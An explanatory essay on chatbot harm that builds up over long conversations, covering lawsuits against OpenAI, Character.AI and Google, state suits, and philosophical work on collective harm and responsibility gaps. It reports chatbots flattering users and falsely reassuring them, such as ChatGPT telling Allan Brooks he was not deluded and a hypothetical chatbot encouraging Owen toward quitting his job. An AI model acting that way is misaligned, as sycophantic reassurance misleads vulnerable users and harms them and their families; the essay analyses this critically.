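| Habib | Context, nearly pure at first | Perhaps nothing | The philosophical theme; the remark about Seneca; the scheduled posts |

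The allegations that a company failed to act would be weakened least if every chatbot reply had been impeccable, because they depend more on the user's messages than on the chatbot's. Adam Raine's reports of his suicide attempts would still be in the transcript, and his parents could still ask why nobody at OpenAI responded to them.

The allegations about design would also survive. The Raines object to memory that was on by default, language that imitates human feeling, flattery and constant availability, which are features of the chatbot rather than individual replies. They allege that the cumulative effect was to replace their son's relationships with people, which is very nearly the definition of cumulative conversational harm. But the parents would lose the most direct evidence linking those features to his death, and a jury might well decide that the features alone do not explain it.

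The cases of some less prominent plaintiffs may be better examples. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who is also suing OpenAI, has described publicly how ChatGPT encouraged him for three weeks to believe that he had made a major mathematical discovery. His story resembles Owen's, but it involves mathematics instead of a motor. However, Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, and it reassured him that he wasn't. A careful reader of the chat would have changed those replies. The recent suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, which Tech Justice Law filed alongside the Habib case, also concern psychosis that allegedly developed over several months. Hill wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both are recovering.

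### The coordinated proceeding in California

California's courts have placed Brooks's case and many others before a single judge. They can do this when similar lawsuits are pending in different counties, so that the parties argue shared questions once. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike in a class action.

Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs asked for coordination in November 2025. Their petition covered eight cases, five on behalf of people who had died and three by people who were still alive. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, covered twelve, including the Raine case and the one for Suzanne Adams's estate. The group is officially titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. They had reason to worry about delay, because the order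 froze all twelve cases and barred any further challenge to the complaints until a judge took charge of the group.

By July the group had grown to about two dozen lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, as Swift reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Microsoft had also become a defendant. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had 33 cases, including the Habib case.

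The plaintiffs' lawyers intend to make one argument out of these different stories. In their petition, they attribute the harm to features that all the users shared: a memory that collected intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going and round-the-clock availability. The Raines' complaint contains the same list almost word for word. This theory suits cumulative harm because it doesn't depend on any single reply, but it invites the objection that hundreds of millions of people used the same features without a breakdown. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the law of defective products.

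### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general also wants to hold Altman "personally liable". Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but they used the same outside lawyers and their complaints share many identical passages. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

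The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the harms the states cite, which range from suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice to bad tax advice and weaker critical thinking. The states also treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. Other claims, such as those about children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes, have little to do with conversations. OpenAI has defended its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

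Whether a case is pure, context or mixed matters much less when a state accuses a company of misleading the public. The state usually has to prove what the company claimed and that the claim was misleading, but it doesn't have to trace one person's death to one conversation. Weaker critical thinking, for example, is a harm that no single reply could cause and no individual plaintiff could easily prove. But such a suit may end in a penalty and a promise to advertise more carefully, without anyone finding out what happened to a particular user.

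### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these cases by early December 2026. The judge in the Garcia case came closest, but she had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and the case then settled. The federal ruling in the Soelberg case decided only whether one court should wait for another, and the known orders in the San Francisco proceeding have dealt with how the cases are organised. If Judge Schulman decides whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, his ruling could shape most of the 33 cases at once, but each family would still have to prove that the conversations caused the harm.

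## Can a series of acts be wrong if no single act is?

A company may argue that it did nothing wrong because it only supplied replies, and each reply was acceptable. This argument assumes that a series of acts can be wrong only if at least one of the acts is wrong. Parfit (1984) attacked that assumption in *Reasons and Persons* with two stories about torture.

In the first story, a thousand torturers have one victim each, who is already in mild pain when the day begins. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any one turn, but by the end the pain is severe. In the second story, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers and argues that each acts just as wrongly as in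 the first story.

His principle is that an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. For the torturers, he adds the condition that each must know what the switches do and believe that enough of the others will press their buttons.

It is hard to say which acts belong to the set. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, points out that a torturer could reply, "My press made no difference, so I'm not one of the people who harmed him." Parfit proposed more detailed principles to settle who is in the group, but later admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to include.

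### Does some reply cross a threshold?

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to condemn such acts without mentioning a group. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, so the expected harm of buying one is the suffering of one chicken.

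Kagan adds that whether a buyer makes a difference depends on the day's total. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, each of them makes a difference, because the butcher would place no order if any one of them stayed at home. If 67 people buy one, none of them makes a difference, because the butcher would still order two crates if any one of them stayed at home.

The same thing can happen to Owen. Suppose he will resign once he is 90% sure of his motor, which on the earlier figures happens at the 38th encouraging reply. If he gets exactly 38, taking away any one of them would have kept him in his job, so the first matters as much as the last, but if he gets 40, taking away any one changes nothing. Kagan asks what to do beforehand, when nobody knows the total.

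Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 has a breakdown over the course of 1,000 replies. The average reply then has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing one, which a company might call negligible. Parfit argues that a tiny chance matters if people take it often enough. Engineers who ignored every one-in-a-million risk in every component of every reactor would fairly soon have a catastrophe. At the rate assumed here, a chatbot that gives a billion replies a day would cause ten breakdowns a day.

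This doesn't make the average reply wrong, since the good it does may easily outweigh the harm of a hundred-millionth of a breakdown. The risk also isn't evenly spread. Kagan accepts that, by his argument, a customer who knows for certain that her purchase won't affect the order does nothing wrong. A chatbot with five weeks of chat history is sometimes in the opposite position, because a reply to a man who has just written that he hasn't slept since Sunday is far riskier than average. But that makes the example a context case rather than a pure one.

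The torture case seems harder for Kagan, because the victim supposedly can't feel the effect of any single switch. Kagan argues that the victim must feel at least one. Suppose he is asked after each switch whether he is in pain. He says no at the start, so if no switch changed how he felt, he would still say no after a thousand. But by then he is in agony, so at least one switch must change his answer, if only from a confident no to a hesitant one.

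Nefsky objects that there may be no such point. The reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), in which no single grain seems to turn a few grains of wheat into a heap, but enough grains make one. Similarly, there may be no particular fish whose removal leaves a lake unable to restock itself healthily. Nefsky (2016) concludes in *Featured Philosop-her* that some acts have no chance of making a difference. If so, their expected harm is zero and Kagan can't condemn them.

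One answer is that Nefsky has mistaken a gradual harm for a vague one. According to *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, the word "healthy" is vague but the number of young fish isn't, and each fish taken (or every few) leaves the stock a little worse off. Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that if each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, so some step must hurt more, even if the victim can't tell which. Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case, but that crossing it may be imperceptible, which doesn't help Kagan if only perceptible differences matter morally.

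Kagan's argument seems stronger than Nefsky's in a case like Owen's. A resignation happens on a definite day, savings fall by definite amounts, and confidence in a motor comes in degrees. Nefsky's objection is more troubling for a harm like the slow loss of a friendship, where it is hard to believe that one more evening with the chatbot made any difference.

### One company instead of a thousand torturers

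The debate matters most to someone who makes only one of the many small contributions to a harm. The company controls all the replies that Owen gets from its chatbot, which puts it closer to the torturer in Parfit's first story, who turns one victim's switch a thousand times. Parfit says this man acts wrongly because the total effect of his turns is severe pain. It would be absurd for him to defend each turn separately.

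Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, draws the same line for pollution. A short pleasure drive may have no perceptible effect, but one can judge a driver's emissions for the whole year. The puzzle becomes much harder when the acts come from different people who each act only once. (Many people inside a company contribute to a chatbot, and dividing responsibility among them is a separate problem.)

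The company chooses the training, standing instructions, memory and filters that determine which reply follows which conversation, rather than choosing each reply individually. Together these might be called a reply policy, and one can therefore ask whether adopting or keeping that policy was wrong.

A policy can be faulty even if everything it produces is acceptable. Suppose a football referee makes forty close calls in a season, all for the home side, and a reviewer who watches the replays finds each one defensible. If each call were an even toss-up, the chance of all forty favoring the home side would be about one in a trillion, so something is wrong with how he decides. A chatbot has the same kind of fault if it mentions only true facts but always picks the ones that support the user's theory.

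Some duties also have no deadline. A parent who never takes a child to the dentist has neglected the child, even though they didn't have to go on any particular day. In the same way, the chatbot should have suggested a better meter at some point in the five weeks, though perhaps it didn't have to on any particular evening. This greatly weakens the earlier doubt about whether pure cases exist. A careful reader might have changed one of the late replies, but we can see that something was missing from the conversation as a whole without identifying which one.

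So the puzzle about adding up harmless acts largely disappears when one company designs the whole series, but this alone doesn't show that the company did wrong. The torturer knows that his turns of the switch will add up to harm, and none of them helps anyone, whereas a company may not have foreseen the harm, and most of its chatbot's replies help somebody. To blame the company, one has to show that it could have foreseen the effects of its policy over many conversations and that a better policy was available. This is an ordinary question about risk, and Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment handles imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's framework does.

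### A policy that is good for nearly everyone

The company's best defence is that a good policy can still harm a few people. Suppose an encouraging chatbot makes a million users a little happier and more persistent, but contributes to ten breakdowns. Few people think grocers should stop selling peanuts because some customers are allergic.

Some philosophers would deny that small benefits can ever outweigh a harm like Owen's, however many people enjoy them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes an example from T. M. Scanlon in which a man called Jones is receiving electric shocks, and someone can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for ten minutes. Contractualists, who ask which principles people could justify to one another, hold that one should free Jones no matter how many viewers it annoys. If that's right, the pleasure many users get from hearing that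 their ideas are good can't justify a breakdown like Owen's.

*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) sets out Parfit's reply. Always favouring the one person with the large stake can leave everybody worse off if the choice is repeated often enough. Suppose a million people take turns to gain a year of life, and each time the others lose one minute. By the end, each person has gained one year and lost about a million minutes, or 1.9 years. A company that sets a policy for a billion conversations is making a repeated choice of this kind. If it banned encouragement to save every user like Owen, it might make nearly everyone worse off, including some future users like him.

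But timing also matters. Before the launch, nobody knows who will break down, and a user might sensibly accept a risk of 1 in 100,000 for a useful tool. Jones is already being hurt, and by the fifth week Owen's position is closer to his than to a new user's. So a small average risk can justify releasing the chatbot without justifying the same encouragement to someone who is visibly getting worse. How much the company must do depends on how reliably it can detect the change.

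Defenders of the policy also tend to compare it with having no chatbot, but the fairer comparison is with a slightly different chatbot. Suppose the company has the chatbot suggest an independent test whenever someone reports a remarkable discovery. Suppose this takes each of the million users ten seconds, or about 2,800 hours in total, and prevents five of the ten breakdowns. The change seems well worth making, and users would still get their encouragement.

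A company could find the best policy available and a few people could still come to harm. The company would seem to have done nothing wrong, though it might still owe those people money.

### When the user turns the dial

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case with only one person to blame. A man agrees to wear a device that gives him a constant electric current. Its dial starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one setting and get $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each time he prefers to take the money. In White's (2017) retelling, by 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to be rid of the device.

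Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that most of us are like the self-torturer "in one way or another". Quinn's solution is to pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when we reach it.

On one view, Owen's own choices reduce the company's responsibility. He opened the chat every evening, ignored his family's doubts, and handed in the letter himself. He could also have borrowed a meter without being told to. An adult is entitled to pursue an unlikely project at his own expense, and a company that treated every enthusiast as if he were ill would insult the many who are well. Owen was also the only one who knew what was at stake at home, so he was in the best position to decide when to stop.

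On the other view, his part changes very little. Quinn's man can try out the settings before he begins, so he knows how much the higher ones hurt, whereas Owen doesn't know where his conversation will lead. Apart from the pain it causes, the device also doesn't affect the man's judgement. The chatbot's replies keep raising Owen's confidence in the motor, and he needs to judge its prospects soundly to know when to stop. Even a user who tries to check may get false reassurance, as Allan Brooks did. Owen has also seen only one such conversation, while the company may have records of thousands and can learn how they tend to end.

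The second view is stronger for a child, for someone who is already ill, and for anyone late in a conversation that has distorted their judgement. The first has some force for a healthy adult in the early weeks. But responsibility isn't a fixed amount, so holding Owen responsible doesn't make the company less responsible. A man who leaves his front door open is careless, but the burglar who walks in is no less guilty. Owen's choices may matter a good deal in dividing the cost between him and the company, but they don't show that the company's policy was reasonable.

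Quinn's solution also suggests a way for a company to intervene without overriding anyone's choices. On day 2 the chatbot could ask Owen what result would make him give up, and remind him of his answer before it drafts a resignation letter.

### Setting a limit when no step is the harmful one

If no particular reply does the harm, any limit on the series will look arbitrary. The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed this problem as "accumulative harm" in *Harm to Others* (1984). His main example is pollution. The exhaust from one car may be harmless, and serious harm begins only when the total passes some threshold. It would be absurd to ban all exhaust, or to allow any amount because each car is harmless. Feinberg argues that a public authority has to decide how much pollution is tolerable in total and then allocate it, taking into account how valuable the different activities are. After that,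 a polluter that exceeds its allowance acts wrongly because it has broken a fair rule, even if its extra smoke would have hurt nobody.

A company could set a limit for its chatbot in the same way. It might require the chatbot to suggest an independent test by its tenth encouraging reply about an untested claim. As with speed limits, the exact number is arbitrary within a range, so eight or twelve would work as well as ten. Thirty would be too late, because in the earlier calculation Owen goes from 6% sure of his motor after ten encouraging replies to 71% sure after thirty.

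Under such a rule, a tenth encouragement without the suggestion is a violation, even if it is no more harmful than the ninth. A check that counts the encouragements can catch it.

Polluters need an allocation because there are many of them, and without one nobody can say whose smoke was too much. A single company has the whole allowance for its own chatbot, so it can be at fault for an excessive total even if no authority has set a limit. But suppose Owen talks to three companies' chatbots, and each encourages him nine times without mentioning a second meter. Every company has stayed within the limit, but he has had 27 encouraging replies and is 58% sure. The companies are in much the same position as the Harmless Torturers, except that they may not know about one another.

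## Who answers when many people contributed?

The people behind a single chatbot are more likely to know of one another than the makers of three different chatbots are, but it can be just as hard to say which of them should answer for what happened to Owen. Thousands of people rated sample replies, a team trained the model, someone switched on the memory, and someone else approved the launch. Each can truthfully say that their own part was small and looked reasonable.

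Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, who wrote a book about it, say it arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any of its members responsible, a definition quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. The problem can arise even if every contribution made a difference, because the contributors may not have known enough or had enough choice to be held responsible.

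### From public officials to machine learning

The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the problem in 1980, with government in mind. Suppose a ministry wrongly stops the pensions of a thousand people. One official drafted the rule, another turned it into a form, a third processed the forms and the minister signed. Thompson argues in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that the two usual responses, blaming the person at the top and blaming everyone together, both distort what responsibility means. The minister may have had no way of knowing, and if everyone is to blame, the official who objected is as guilty as the one who ignored her. He would judge each person separately, by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

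Blaming the person at the top can also be a ritual. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned in 2015 after the company's cheating on emissions tests came to light. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* recounts that he accepted responsibility but denied any wrongdoing.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits how each barrier has changed with machine learning. More people now contribute to a product, because a company can build it around a model that another company trained, and that model is itself the work of many people. A second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard, which is more plausible with machine learning because some error is unavoidable.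 If engineers promise that a tumour detector will be right 94% of the time and it is, they can say that the tumours it missed were expected.

The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The last is ownership without liability, in which a company claims strong rights over its software but uses its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The company may also use trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out.

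Google's remark after Jonathan Gavalas's death that AI models "are not perfect" comes close to the excuse about bugs. Cooper and colleagues also notice that a company can switch excuses, calling a mistake a bug if nobody accepts that the system performed within its expected error, or the other way around. If Owen's chatbot had told him to stop taking his lithium, the company could call that message a bug and say that the chatbot worked as designed during the other five weeks. But this would be a poor excuse for those five weeks, since the company chose the design.

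### Five conditions and eight roles

Van de Poel and his co-authors use five conditions to decide whether a person is responsible for a harm:

1. Capacity: the person was capable of responsible action, unlike a small child or someone with a severe mental illness.
2. Causality: the person helped to cause the harm or failed to prevent it.
3. Knowledge: the person knew that something could go wrong, or could have known.
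4. Freedom: nobody forced the person to act that way.
5. Wrongdoing: the person did something they should not have done.

Suppose one company trained the model that Owen used and another built the chatbot around it. For each contributor, the table lists a plausible role and the condition that is most in doubt.

| Role | Part in Owen's case | Main doubt | To blame if they... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Preferred the warmer of two sample replies | Knowledge of how the choices would combine | Clicked at random |
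| Researcher | Tuned the rewards that made the model agreeable | Freedom: could warn but not stop a launch | Saw the flattery in tests and kept quiet |
| Product manager | Turned memory on for everyone | Wrongdoing: memory helps most users | Pushed for longer chats after learning what they did |
| Safety reviewer | Ran the required tests, all on single replies | Knowledge of long conversations | Certified long conversations without testing any |
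| Executive | Set the launch date and decided which tests could delay it | Knowledge: had a one-page summary | Ignored warnings, or made sure none arrived |
| Model supplier | Trained a general-purpose model | Causality: others adapted it afterwards | Hid a known weakness from the deployer |
| Deployer | Chose the standing instructions and filters, kept the chats | Knowledge, until complaints came in | Left the chats unexamined after complaints |
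| User | Opened the chat every evening and resigned | Capacity, by the fifth week | Ignored a clear warning while still well |

If nobody did what the last column describes, nobody in the table is clearly to blame. Yet together they may have known enough to prevent the harm. Suppose the researcher knew that the model agreed more as conversations grew longer, the product manager knew that some people chatted for four hours a night, and a customer support employee had a folder of letters from frightened spouses. None of them could have foreseen Owen's breakdown alone, but anyone with all three pieces of information could have. In the passage that Quartz quotes, van de Poel and his co-authors write that a group can meet the knowledge condition even if none of its members does.

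*Gone with the Wind*, a paper about contamination from genetically modified crops, points out that when a person knew little, foreseeability, wrongdoing and causality are also hard to judge. Much therefore depends on whether the test is what people knew or what they could have known. The first test excuses the executive with the one-page summary, and any other executive who asks for short summaries. Under the second, that executive is the first person to question, because nobody else could have asked the researcher, the product manager and customer support to compare notes. The second test is better because the first rewards a company for keeping its leaders ignorant.

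The causality condition needs similar care. Suppose a launch requires two signatures and three executives sign. Each can say that the launch would have gone ahead without them. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe a similar case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the portions are enough to poison it. They think all three are equally responsible. They suggest that a person may meet the causality condition if her act would have decided the outcome in some possible scenario, though they concede that this requirement may be too weak. An executive easily meets it, because her signature would have been decisive if only one colleague had signed. A rater who made one choice among hundreds of thousands might technically meet it too, but she would still fail the knowledge condition.

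### When two companies share the work

Establishing who knew what is harder when the contributors work for different firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes interviews by Widder and Nafus in which engineers tended to take responsibility only for the components they controlled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may not pass on what they know about risks, probably because of commercial confidentiality, and that some risks come from how the parts interact.

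Owen's chatbot could easily have a risk of that kind. The supplier tests its model without memory, because the memory belongs to the deployer. The deployer assumes the supplier has dealt with flattery, so it tests only whether the memory recalls facts correctly. Neither tests whether stored facts make the model more flattering, as they did in the experiments described earlier.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By that standard, the deployer bears most of the responsibility in Owen's case, because it had his chats and could change the memory, the instructions and the filters. The supplier would bear a larger share if it knew that its model became less reliable in long conversations and didn't tell its customers. When one company does both jobs, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT,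 it can't blame a separate supplier.

### A product that no reviewer would approve

A company can reach a decision that nobody in it supports. Suppose three safety reviewers assess whether a chatbot's single replies are safe, whether its long conversations are safe, and whether it is safe for vulnerable people. The reviewers agree that the chatbot should launch only if it passes on all three questions.

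| Reviewer | Single replies | Long conversations | Vulnerable people | Would launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| Ben | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| Chloe | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If the company takes a majority vote on each question, the chatbot passes all three and goes on sale, even though every reviewer would vote against launching it if asked directly. This is the doctrinal paradox, which takes its name from courts, where a panel of judges can disagree in the same way about the elements of a case.

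OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 was somewhat similar, because good results for the separate changes outweighed some testers' doubts about the update as a whole. No vote like the one in the table took place, as far as anyone knows.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can always avoid this kind of inconsistency if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives each member equal weight and treats every question in the same way. A company that wants a consistent position therefore has to overrule a majority of its reviewers on at least one point. It can launch a chatbot that all three would refuse to launch, or it can refuse the launch and reject the majority's view on at least one of the three questions.

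In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that an organisation can hold a view that isn't simply the view of its members. They think an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can assess the evidence about them, and controls which one it takes. A company deciding on a launch seems to meet all three conditions. If only individuals could be responsible, Ana, Ben and Chloe could each truthfully say they had opposed the launch, and nobody would answer for it.

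Individualists reply that somebody can usually be held responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss Pettit's "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. They argue that philosophers are too quick to claim that such gaps in responsibility exist. In the example, somebody chose to count votes question by question. Somebody probably also saw from the completed table that every reviewer had failed the chatbot on something, and still sent the chatbot to launch. If long conversations turn out to be dangerous, Ana and Chloe were wrong to pass them.

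Braham and van Hees elsewhere distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The launch looks more like fragmented responsibility, with Ana and Chloe responsible for one mistake and the designer of the procedure for another.

The individualists are right that before declaring nobody at fault, we should look for the person who saw the table. But Ana and Chloe may have made an honest mistake, and the designer may have left years ago, when the procedure was sensible because the chatbot had no memory and conversations were short. Each of them could then deserve very little blame even though the harm is large. Only the company was there throughout, and it had the authority to review the procedure. It can also change the procedure and compensate Owen,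 which Ana can't do. These are reasons to blame the company, but they don't excuse anyone who kept quiet.

This argument works for an organisation, which has procedures for making decisions, but not for the three unrelated companies whose chatbots each encouraged Owen nine times. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that when a random collection of people fails to act, each person may be responsible, but the collection itself can't be. The three companies have no joint procedure that anyone could criticise, so either each company answers for its own chatbot or nobody does. Even for organised groups, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* records a long dispute about whether members should share the blame for what the group did. A receptionist at OpenAI, for example, isn't necessarily to blame for something the company did.

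### Can there be a harm that nobody answers for?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more radical problem, which could arise even if one person built the whole system. An ordinary machine does what its maker designed it to do, so when it fails, one can blame the maker for the design or the operator for misuse. A learning machine acquires its behaviour from data and experience. Matthias argued that because its maker can't predict what it will do, the maker lacks the control that would make blame fair. The machine isn't a moral agent, so one can't blame it either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) credits him with coining the term "responsibility gap" for this problem.

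Chatbots fit his description fairly well, since even their developers can't predict a particular reply. But blame may not require such a precise prediction. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, imagines a die that does damage only if the same number comes up five times in a row. Nobody chooses how the die lands, and any single roll is harmless, but the maker can work out how often the damage will happen. Five rolls of a fair die will all match about once in 1,296 attempts, and somebody who rolls it a thousand times has nearly an even chance of such a run. The maker knowingly sold a die that people would roll many times, so it should at least have warned them.

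The example suits cumulative harm particularly well because the danger comes from repetition. OpenAI could find out how a thousand long conversations with enthusiastic inventors tend to go, even though it couldn't have known that Owen would quit his job on day 36.

Hilbert goes further and argues that there is never a responsibility gap with current AI. People choose the goal that a model is trained toward, the data, the setting in which it is used, and the checks afterwards. If another model supplies the training signal, a person gave that model its task. The chain of human intentions never breaks, however long it becomes. How much responsibility each person bears then depends on how specific their intention was and what they could have foreseen. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly concludes that responsibility belongs to the people who design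 a system and delegate tasks to it.

However, a chain of intentions only shows who was involved. The rater intended to choose the better reply, and the researcher intended to make the model helpful. If neither could have foreseen the harm, nobody is to blame even though the chain is unbroken. This is the situation that worried Matthias. Hilbert's argument rules out the excuse that the machine did it, which some legislatures have now barred companies from using in court, but we still have to check the five conditions for each person.

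Daniel Tigard rejects the gap for a different reason in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice with several forms, some of which remain appropriate when others don't. We can demand an explanation, object to what happened, or insist on repairs and changes without first proving that someone had full control.

Van de Poel and Sand give the example of suddenly slapping somebody you are talking to. She is entitled to ask why as long as she reasonably suspects that you were in control, even if it turns out that you had a seizure and don't deserve blame. If you have hurt her, you should also help her and call a doctor, whether or not you had a seizure. Similarly, Owen's wife can demand an explanation from the company before anyone knows whether it did wrong, and the company may owe the family help even if its explanation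 is a good one.

They also argue that people can sometimes reasonably take on responsibility for something they don't yet control, and then work to gain control of it. A company that can't predict its chatbot's replies would do this by monitoring conversations, periodically checking that the safeguards still work, and replacing those that don't.

Matthias and his critics may both be right, but about different periods. A company may have a good excuse in the first months of a new kind of chatbot, but not once it has evidence of the pattern. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so it can hardly call later failures of this kind unforeseeable. For earlier harms, such as Adam Raine's death that April, whether the company has a good excuse depends partly on internal records that the public hasn't seen.

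### Blame and the nearest human

When responsibility is hard to assign, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), using cases such as Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they rarely did so. The public paid far more attention to the pilots' errors than to the automation that had left them so little practice.

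A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control. Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it shows how this happens but not how often. Cooper and colleagues describe manufacturers similarly treating "the human user as scapegoat", and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example. The company says the driver misused the system, which draws attention away from an unclear or misleading design.

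With a chatbot, the nearest human is usually the user. Owen typed every prompt and handed in the letter himself. After Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI said he had edited some of the replies to make them explicit. OpenAI told customers in its usage policy what they may not do. Some of this can be true and relevant. But nobody trained Owen to supervise a chatbot, whereas a pilot is trained and paid to supervise the autopilot. Owen is also the person who got hurt, so he would bear both the injury and the blame for it.

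Newer safeguards may put other people in that position, such as those who review alarms for OpenAI's trusted contact feature. Suppose a reviewer who has already handled forty alarms that morning dismisses a real one, and the user dies. Her name is on the decision, so a newspaper could easily blame her for the death. It would be fairer to ask first who decided how many alarms she handled and how much of the conversation she could see.

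### Suppliers, founders and executives in court

A court has to decide who can be held responsible, because a lawsuit needs a defendant. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway kept the company that ran Character.AI, its two founders and Google in the Garcia lawsuit, though for different reasons.

Google is in the position of a supplier. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, told Law360 that it was historic to treat Google as potentially liable for a component part, the technology underlying the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Google answered that it and Character.AI were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

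Under the usual American rule, the maker of a sound component isn't liable for every product that contains it. A company that sells standard bolts, for example, isn't liable for a badly designed ladder. It can be liable if the bolts are defective, or if it takes a substantial part in fitting them into the design and that makes the ladder dangerous. By analogy, a supplier that offers the same general-purpose model to everyone has a fairly good defence, but its defence is much weaker if it helps turn the model into a romantic companion for teenagers.

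Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted the harm, partly by providing cloud services. Renting out computers is normally innocent, so the claim depended on what Google knew. The judge thought the allegations, which included concerns inside Google in 2021, could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that at this stage she couldn't consider evidence of what either company had done about those concerns since. Such evidence might have changed the result later, but the case settled, so no court will decide whether it would have.

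Bloomberg Law reported that the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, also stayed in the case. According to Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by lawyers on Garcia's side, the court had jurisdiction over them because they were personally involved in the product. Jurisdiction allows a Florida court to hear the claims against them but doesn't make them liable.

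Personal involvement also matters for liability. American law generally doesn't make executives pay for a company's wrongs merely because they run it, but they can be personally liable for wrongs they directed, authorised or took part in. This is close to Thompson's view that we should judge officials by what they themselves did and knew. The legal rule also gives plaintiffs a reason to look for a particular decision by a particular person.

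Suits against OpenAI have also named other defendants. The Raines named Sam Altman, and Florida and Texas have since done the same. The lawsuit for Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that Altman personally overrode safety objections to get GPT-4o to market. It also names Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and business partner, alleging that Microsoft approved the model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. Twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors are also defendants. California plaintiffs often include such placeholders, which they can replace with names once the company's documents show who did what.

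If the allegation about Altman is true, he heard the objections to the release and overruled them himself, so his part in it isn't a problem of many hands. If the documents show only a series of meetings in which everyone relied on somebody else's assessment, the case against him would be weak, though the case against the company may still be strong.

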